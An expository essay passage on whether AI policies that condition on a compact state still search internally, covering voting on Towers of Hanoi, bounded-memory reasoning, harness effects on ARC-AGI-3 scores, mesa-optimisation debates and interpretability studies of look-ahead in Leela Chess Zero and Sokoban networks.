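Suppose p is 0.999, which is roughly the accuracy they report for responses of normal length. The chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error is then:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | less than 10^−455 |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

With a lead of three, the system made every move correctly. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

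Voting works this well only if the errors are mostly independent. The hardest move took 18 rounds of voting because the model kept reading one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistaking the bottom disk for the top one. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded responses that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong and to repeat the same error.

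Short calls make the voting affordable. If each call produced m moves, two answers would agree only if all m moves matched. The paper's formula implies that, with p = 0.999, making 10,000 moves per call would cost about 22,000 times as much in total as making one move per call.

The run shows that a long, new and successful sequence does not require a search over sequences. Each call chose its move from the position and a short rule. Voting compared several answers to the same question by counting them, without working out where the moves would lead. Some calls listed the possible moves and rejected the illegal ones, but this compared options only one move ahead.

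Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the summary because they wanted to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight behind it. The result therefore doesn't show that a model could have found either one.

### Earlier mistakes in the text

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, kept the history but altered its contents. They gave language models a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The model needs only the latest total and the new word, so earlier mistakes should not affect whether it does the next addition correctly.

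Almost all the models got the first addition right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent would take 69 turns to reach that point, so accuracy per turn must have fallen as the runs went on.

A longer history could cause this by itself. To test whether errors also contributed, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also became less accurate when it contained errors.

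These models were therefore relying on more than the latest total. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models continue the pattern in the text, because most of their training consists of predicting what comes next. Text with many wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely. Removing the earlier turns reduced the problem, while telling the models to check their answers didn't fully solve it. Sinha and colleagues also report the effect in more realistic agent tasks, including the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld.

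Errors in the history had no such effect on Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering. This doesn't prove that those models use a compact summary. Sinha and colleagues found that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, so the models may have added up all the words again, which would use more of the history than necessary. The cause is also uncertain. It could be that these models were trained by reinforcement learning to succeed at tasks, or that they don't see their reasoning from earlier turns.

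Written reasoning also helped in another test, in which a model received many words at once. Even the largest models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers without it, but with it GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. Writing gives a model somewhere to keep a subtotal, although a sum can in principle be computed in parallel without one.

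### Reasoning with a bounded memory

The position of the disks and the running total are obvious summaries. But for a mathematics problem, nobody can say in advance which parts of a long argument the model will need later. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the model's own writing as the summary.

The Delethink method divides a model's reasoning into chunks. The model writes up to 8,000 tokens, and the system then deletes everything except the question, about the first hundred tokens of reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens. The model continues from there. After five chunks it has written up to 24,000 tokens, but it has never had more than about 8,000 tokens of reasoning in its context.

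Aghajohari and colleagues used this method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 competition problems. It did at least as well on mathematics tests as the same model trained to reason for 24,000 tokens with the full history. A version that could write only 8,000 tokens in total did worse, so the extra chunks were useful. Halving the chunks to 4,000 tokens made little difference. With 2,000-token chunks, which carry over only 1,000 tokens, the model did considerably worse, but training still improved it.

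Models not trained in this method could often work under it too. On a graduate-level science test, the majority answer from GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger model, was right for 161 questions with the deletions and 159 without them. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that models restate the results they need as they go, perhaps because the human reasoning in their training data follows the same pattern.

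The method also saves computation. A transformer compares each new token with all the previous ones in its context, so the computation needed for full-history reasoning grows with the square of its length, while with deletions it grows in proportion to the length. For reasoning that averages 96,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 months on one H100 chip, compared with 27 months for the standard method.

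A bounded state can still have an enormous number of possible values. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^20,000 different texts of 4,000 tokens, so the model will practically never receive the same one twice. The experiments show that the model can work without most of its history, but they don't show that it receives states it has seen before. It still has to treat different texts alike when they mean the same thing.

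Crosswords can be difficult for this method because the solver has to remember every word already in the grid, and those words may be in the deleted text. Without special training, the large models did about as well with deletions as without them on 7 by 7 puzzles. On 14 by 14 puzzles they did worse, though they still solved some.

### Training on states instead of histories

A compact state may also make a task easier to learn. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) compares two small networks on a combination lock with ten positions and two buttons. One network received the current position, and the other received the list of earlier presses. The first learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, while the second still hadn't opened the lock after 800,000.

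The position has ten possible values, while there are 1,023 possible lists of up to nine presses. That is still few enough to try in 800,000 steps, so the network's failure must also be due to how it explored or generalised, not only to the number of histories.

Yuan and Xie then trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on three kinds of puzzle, using the same reinforcement-learning algorithm for both. One version received its previous actions, while the other received the current state of the puzzle, which a separate component updated after every action.

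| Puzzle | Sees its earlier actions | Sees the current state |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Sokoban | 2.5% | 76.1% |
| Futoshiki | 0.2% | 75.0% |

(Futoshiki resembles Sudoku, but has "greater than" and "less than" signs between some of the squares.)

The difference is very large for Sokoban and Futoshiki. A model given only its past actions, unlike one given the state, has to reconstruct the board before it can choose a move, and an error in the reconstruction leads to a bad move. The results support the reply where the state is known, because the same model learned far more from states than from histories, even in Sokoban, where one push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

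Yuan and Xie draw a broader conclusion. Some researchers believe that reinforcement learning mostly makes language models better at producing solutions they could already find occasionally, whereas AlphaZero discovered new strategies. Yuan and Xie blame the use of the history as the state. They cite a lower bound by Foster and colleagues for training that penalises a model for departing from its starting behaviour. The number of sampled responses must be at least on the order of

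min{C, exp(R/β)},

where C is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the best policy and under the starting model, R is the maximum reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. If C is a billion, R is 1 and β is 0.05, this gives e^20, or about 485 million responses. C compares whole responses, so it can grow exponentially with their length, like trajectory coverage.

Three logic puzzles are not enough to show that this is the main limit on training language models. AlphaZero also had exact rules, a built-in search and as many practice games as it could play.

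### Compaction and the two Astra scores

Developers of commercial agents already shorten the history. When a conversation becomes too long, context compaction replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. Truncation, a cruder method, drops the oldest messages.

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test of this because summaries for its games are hard to specify beforehand. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. The results also depend on the harness, the software that controls what the model sees at each turn.

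OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of truncation, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI was testing its own product, and it didn't report a separate score for each change.

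In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for a newer model on two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. These are the scores on the semi-private games, in percent:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
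|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings, but the gap is at least 35 points at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. What an agent carries from one turn to the next can clearly matter a great deal. (TNW also warns against the widely quoted comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, because Sol's score comes from the Standard harness.)

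The Provider Adapter changes both compaction and the preserved reasoning, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes to the gain. It also can't show whether Astra needs a longer history or just a better summary. The preserved reasoning is hidden, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains a compact description of the game or a detailed record of past attempts. Some of the gap may also arise because OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, which makes the Standard harness unfamiliar to them.

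The visible notes are better evidence of a compact state. In one game Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the time, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything, and the direction the player is facing. Nobody had told Astra to keep these facts.

Other notes listed several actions to take in order. An agent that reads such a note at its next turn conditions on a state that already contains part of a plan. Its policy at that turn may be very simple, because the agent did the planning earlier.

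### When finding the summary is part of the task

The researchers knew a sufficient summary for the Towers of Hanoi before the run began, whereas Astra had to find one in ARC-AGI-3. Many real tasks are more like ARC-AGI-3, and choosing a summary for them can be as hard as choosing the actions.

Yuan and Xie propose states for practical tasks. For a program-repair agent, the state would be the current code and the latest test results. For a mathematical proof, it would be the results established so far. These summaries leave out a great deal of text, perhaps too much. Suppose an agent tries a repair, finds that it makes the program slower, undoes it, and reruns the tests. The code and the test results are now the same as before, so an agent that sees only these will be just as likely to try the same repair again.

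The code may describe the program completely, but it doesn't plainly show everything the agent has learned, such as that caching the results makes the program slower. The agent's state therefore has to include what it has learned as well as the code. Similarly, when an agent is working on a proof, its state has to include the approaches that failed as well as the established results.

Writing a summary is also an action with delayed effects. Suppose a research agent runs 50 experiments and condenses them to "None of the compounds worked," which seems adequate at the time. If the agent later suspects that the laboratory was too warm, it can't check unless it kept the temperature records.

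The agent may have to look ahead to decide what to keep when the later use is unusual, which would support the novelty argument. In other cases, a learned habit, such as always recording the conditions of an experiment, would be enough. Aghajohari and colleagues' results suggest that language models already have useful habits of this kind in mathematics, but a competition problem is much shorter and more self-contained than a research project.

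Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at having models break up a task themselves. In their system, some calls split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on which split to use, and others solved the pieces. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem that multiplied two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. Choosing among candidate splits is closer to search than following a supplied rule. But multiplication has a well-known method for breaking it into steps, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no such decomposition, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

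## Whether a state-conditioned policy can still search inside

The term "state-conditioned" describes a policy's inputs and outputs, so a state-conditioned policy may or may not search to compute its output, as the table of arrows and the route-measuring program illustrate.

A network can even have search built into it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of TreeQN, a network designed to estimate how good each action is using a tree search over its own compressed descriptions of future states. Its input is a state and its output is a value for each action, as with many networks that don't search.

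The state-conditioned reply therefore removes one reason to expect search, but gives no reason to rule it out. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a network searches, and then watches it complete a thousand long, new runs. If a network would be equally likely to complete them with or without search, the estimate should stay at 30 percent, rather than rising to 100 percent as the novelty argument implies it should.

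### Selection inside control

In *Selection vs Control*, the agent theorist Abram Demski divides optimisation into selection and control. A selection process tests options to find out how good each one is, and only its final choice counts. For example, a bridge-design program can test thousands of designs that would collapse before it settles on one that holds. A control process follows a single path through the world, so every action counts. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly one route and then go back to try another.

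A state-conditioned policy carrying out a task is a control process, but controllers differ in how much they search. A thermostat corrects the temperature without comparing options. A guided missile may use a simple model to track its target, but Demski expects it to steer by fixed formulas. A chess program gets only one attempt at each game, but it considers many moves before it plays one. According to Demski, the best way we know to build a very powerful controller is to put a selection process inside it. That process uses a model of the world, so its results can be only as good as the model.

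A selection process can also contain a controller. A chess program uses computing time it can't get back on each option it examines, so it needs a good rule for deciding what to examine next. Demski ended up unsure whether selection and control are two kinds of system or two ways of analysing the same system.

Millidge distinguishes direct from amortised optimisation by when the optimisation happens, but one kind can contain the other. He treats mesa-optimisation as the possibility that training an amortised policy produces a direct optimiser inside it. This could happen because, for some problems, solving the problem may be the best way to predict its solution.

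He thought that the neural networks of the time made this difficult. They pass each input through a fixed number of layers, whereas a powerful search has to repeat its steps many times and follow different branches. The same limit weakens the argument that training favours search because a search procedure is a short program. The program is short, but it takes more computing time to run. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* points out that a network has a fixed amount of computation, and that gradient descent doesn't strongly favour short programs.

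### Does strong chess require search?

Chess became the main example in a disagreement about whether a network could do without search. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a deep Q-network, which learns the value of each action from rewards, would plausibly have to run something like a tree search internally if it learned to play chess well. A footnote limits this claim to reasonable amounts of computation, because a network of unlimited size could store the best move for every position.

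The AI researcher Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the online version of the argument. He thought that a large enough network, with enough training, could play chess well using a very large number of learned heuristics. He was also fairly sure that AlphaZero would still be very good if someone switched off its search during play. Shah granted that a small built-in tree search would improve any such network, so he expected the best program for a given amount of computing power to use both heuristics and search.

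Shah also questioned whether search copes so well with new situations. Search requires knowing which actions are available, what they would lead to, and how good the results would be. AlphaZero could use the exact rules of the game for this. The agents that learned the video games Dota and StarCraft did not use AlphaZero's approach, and Shah thought most of their optimisation happened during training. He acknowledged that they might have been searching internally without anyone being able to tell.

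He then made the stronger claim that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance. Another commenter replied with a game based on SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a string of 256 bits that looks random. Two players take turns adding A or B to the end of a string and replacing the result with its SHA-256 hash. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit is 1. Nobody knows a rule of thumb for predicting that bit, so a player apparently has to calculate the hashes for the possible continuations.

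If the string always starts out empty, however, the players can face only 1,023 different positions, and a table with one letter for each would be enough. The commenter therefore also suggested a version with one player and a random starting string. If this string has 256 bits, there are about 10^77 possible starts, and practically every position will be new. These are the chances of winning:

| Method | Chance of winning |
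|---|---|
| Choose every letter at random | 50% |
| Calculate both results before the last letter | 75% |
| Calculate all four results of the last two letters | 94% |
| Calculate all eight results of the last three letters | 99.6% |

In this game, the current string is a complete state. The theorem guarantees that a perfect state-conditioned policy exists, but nobody knows how to compute its choices without comparing continuations. The search only has to go three moves ahead, so even a short task can need search.

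Shah agreed that the hash game was an exception. He had meant his claim to apply to "realistic" tasks, though he didn't yet know how to define them. A third participant suggested machine learning as a realistic task that seems hard to do without search. Shah answered that people learn reasonably well without searching, depending on how loosely one uses the word.

The same participant had watched their child play logic puzzles. At the start of a new game, the child tried moves at random and backtracked when they failed. With practice she recognised solutions earlier and earlier, sometimes as soon as she saw a new level, until the puzzles changed and she had to return to trial and error. This suggests that whether a task requires search can depend on how much the player has practised similar cases.

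The hash game refutes the claim that heuristics are always enough. It is weak evidence about most other tasks, because cryptographers design hash functions to have no regularities a learner could use. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network later played very well without a built-in search, which supported Shah's prediction about performance. Hubinger and colleagues' claim was about what happens inside such a network, so playing strength alone can't settle it.

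A network might also fall somewhere between pure heuristics and explicit search. *clarifying mesa optimization* compares current models to a chess grandmaster who has one second to make a move and probably relies on heuristics from years of play, with no time for an elaborate tree search. The post therefore advises researchers to look for a messy collection of heuristics with some search-like abilities, which would be harder to recognise than a textbook algorithm.

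### Future moves inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela Chess Zero's network can look ahead without its external tree search. The network takes a position and gives a probability to every legal move, and on its own it reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. Leela's developers trained it to imitate the results of tree searches by an earlier model, so it is an amortised policy in the sense of Amos and Millidge.

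The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Each layer calculates a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Researchers can therefore change the activations for one square and see how this affects the network's choice of move.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They removed those that Leela got wrong and those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because heuristics might be enough for the latter. This left about 22,500 puzzles, each with a single best line of play. They numbered the moves of both players together, so the third move is the player's second, made after the opponent's reply.

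They used activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They ran Leela on both positions, then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the run on the original. If this made the correct move much less likely, the original activations for that square contained information that Leela's choice of that move depended on.

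The square where the player's piece lands on the third move was unusually important. Patching it in a middle layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50 percent down to 13 percent. (The log odds of a move with probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).) For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the square where the first move lands and the square they had changed. These effects averaged 0.55, which would take 50 percent down to 37 percent.

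Jenner and colleagues also found that one of the network's 360 attention heads, which pass information between squares, carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Each head uses a table of numbers to set how much information every square receives from every other. Setting one of the roughly 1.5 million numbers in these tables to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles.

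Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces. If the third move puts a rook on a certain square, the researchers could block information from that square in the rook heads to stop Leela from using what the rook would do there. Blocking the heads for the right piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles, while blocking those for other pieces had little effect.

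Finally, they trained a probe, a small model used to extract information from a network's activations. The probe identified the third move with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on an untrained copy of Leela, so most of the information came from what Leela had learned.

The probe alone would be weak evidence of look-ahead, because a network could calculate a likely future move and never use it. The interventions are stronger evidence, because they show that Leela's choice depends on information about the later move. They still don't establish search. Jenner and colleagues say they examined a single line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several. They also chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, so their results don't show how Leela handles ordinary positions.

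### Two lines at once

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looks for signs that Leela considers alternatives. Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where Leela gave each line's first move a probability of about one half. Patching the squares for the third move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move.

Some of that effect is automatic, because when two moves share almost all the probability, making one less likely makes the other more likely. The more informative result is that disturbing a later move in one line affects the choice of first move at all. Leela seems to use information about the later moves of both lines when it chooses between them.

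This comes close to internal search. But Cruz's experiment doesn't show that Leela evaluates each line separately. Leela might instead recognise two promising patterns and favour the more familiar one. Cruz says he can't determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

Cruz also tested how far ahead Leela looks. Patching the squares for the fifth move affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle. A probe could read the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, only poorly, though still better than from an untrained network. Cruz puts Leela's limit at about this move. The same attention head carried information back from the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests a general mechanism, but the head's importance varied with the pattern of moves and with whether checkmate was near.

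### When look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

A network that looks ahead may not act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer and skipped the rest. In many puzzles, a middle layer gave the right move but the final output did not. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" that otherwise met Jenner and colleagues' conditions.

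They repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles, and Leela's look-ahead was apparently working normally. Probes could still decode the later moves of the correct line, and interventions on those moves still affected the probability of the correct first move, though somewhat less than before.

The later layers had replaced the correct move with a safer one. About 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles involved sacrificing a piece, and in 68 percent Leela played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues then steered the network's activations away from safe moves, and Leela solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. Preferring safe moves makes sense in most games, where a sacrifice is usually a mistake. The last layer also makes Leela far stronger overall, raising its tournament rating from 1670 to 2268.

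Leela has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. Comparing the two estimates would therefore nearly always have favored the correct move, so Leela's choices in these puzzles did not come from a complete search over its options. They are better explained by a mixture of look-ahead and heuristics, in which the heuristics sometimes outweigh the evidence from look-ahead.

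### Plans inside a Sokoban network

A network that can store intermediate results has more time to search, because it can continue a calculation from one step to the next. Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to favour mesa-optimizers for this reason.

Bush, Chung and colleagues studied such a network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. It plays Sokoban on an 8 by 8 board with four boxes. It learned from rewards for results over 250 million moves, without a built-in planner or a separate model of the game. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. Because the board shows the complete state, the network doesn't need this memory to know where the boxes are, and can use it to hold an unfinished plan.

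Earlier researchers had found that networks of this design solve more levels when they get extra computing time, as a planner would. Bush and colleagues wanted evidence of planning from inside the network. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, it evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influenced its actions.

They trained probes to predict two things for each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The probes had only 160 parameters and received only that square's activations, but they did far better than similar probes that received the board itself. The network had therefore calculated much of its future behaviour in advance.

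When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets. Several paths developed at once, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, which looks for a route from both ends until the two parts meet. In one level, the network started with an obvious route that turned out to be impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed the target for a box.

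The researchers also found that changing the activations that represent a plan could steer the network into forming and carrying out a different one. The plans therefore influence its behaviour. They appeared during training at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra computing time.

This is better evidence of search than the Leela experiments, because the network abandons one route for another. The evidence that it evaluates routes is still largely qualitative, since it comes from examples of plans changing. Plans could also change if the network kept repairing one plan without comparing it with another.

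In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a Sokoban network of the same design. They found activations that represent both a path and something like its value. The strength of these activations helps determine when the network backtracks and which branch of a plan survives, so the network has the main parts of a comparison between alternatives. Its method differs from standard search because it plans for each box separately and doesn't keep a single description of every future position.

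The Sokoban results show that training can produce internal search in a network whose designers didn't build it in. We can't infer from these results how often this happens, because researchers chose Sokoban for its emphasis on planning and the network's design suits the game unusually well. The network keeps activations for each square and repeats the same operations.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its environment

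A system that searches internally needs some way to predict what its actions would do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model. This here means an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

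The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that the agent can see the state, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as input. A goal can have several stages, which the agent must complete in order, and the number of stages is the goal's depth. For every goal up to some depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its permitted failure rate.

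The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. The researcher gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. The agent can predict that the door will open at most k times in 100 presses, or more than k times, and it has to commit to one prediction with its first action. Then it presses the button 100 times, returning to the same state after each press.

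A perfect agent chooses the more likely prediction. If the door opens 30 percent of the time, the agent predicts "more than k" when k is 29 and "at most k" when k is 30. The researcher can find this switch by asking about every value of k, which reveals the probability to within about one percentage point. Now suppose the agent's success rate may be as low as half the best possible. It can then choose the less likely prediction only when that prediction has at least a one-in-three chance of being right, so the switch still comes between 28 and 32.

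Deeper goals allow more presses and therefore a more accurate estimate. With a single press, the agent's choice reveals only whether the door is more likely to open than to stay shut, so the agent would choose the same way for a door that opens 60 percent of the time as for one that opens 90 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that handles only immediate goals need not have learned the transition probabilities.

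The theorem suggests that model-free training, which gives the agent no model of its environment, can still produce one if the agent becomes general enough. It doesn't apply to the table of arrows for crossing the grid, because that table serves only one goal.

A world model predicts what an action would do, while search also requires generating several actions and choosing among their results. The theorem can't establish that an agent searches, since its assumptions concern only which actions the agent takes for each goal and history. The researcher could recover the door's probability in the same way from an enormous table that lists a good action for every combination of goal and history, even though using the table involves no comparison of actions.
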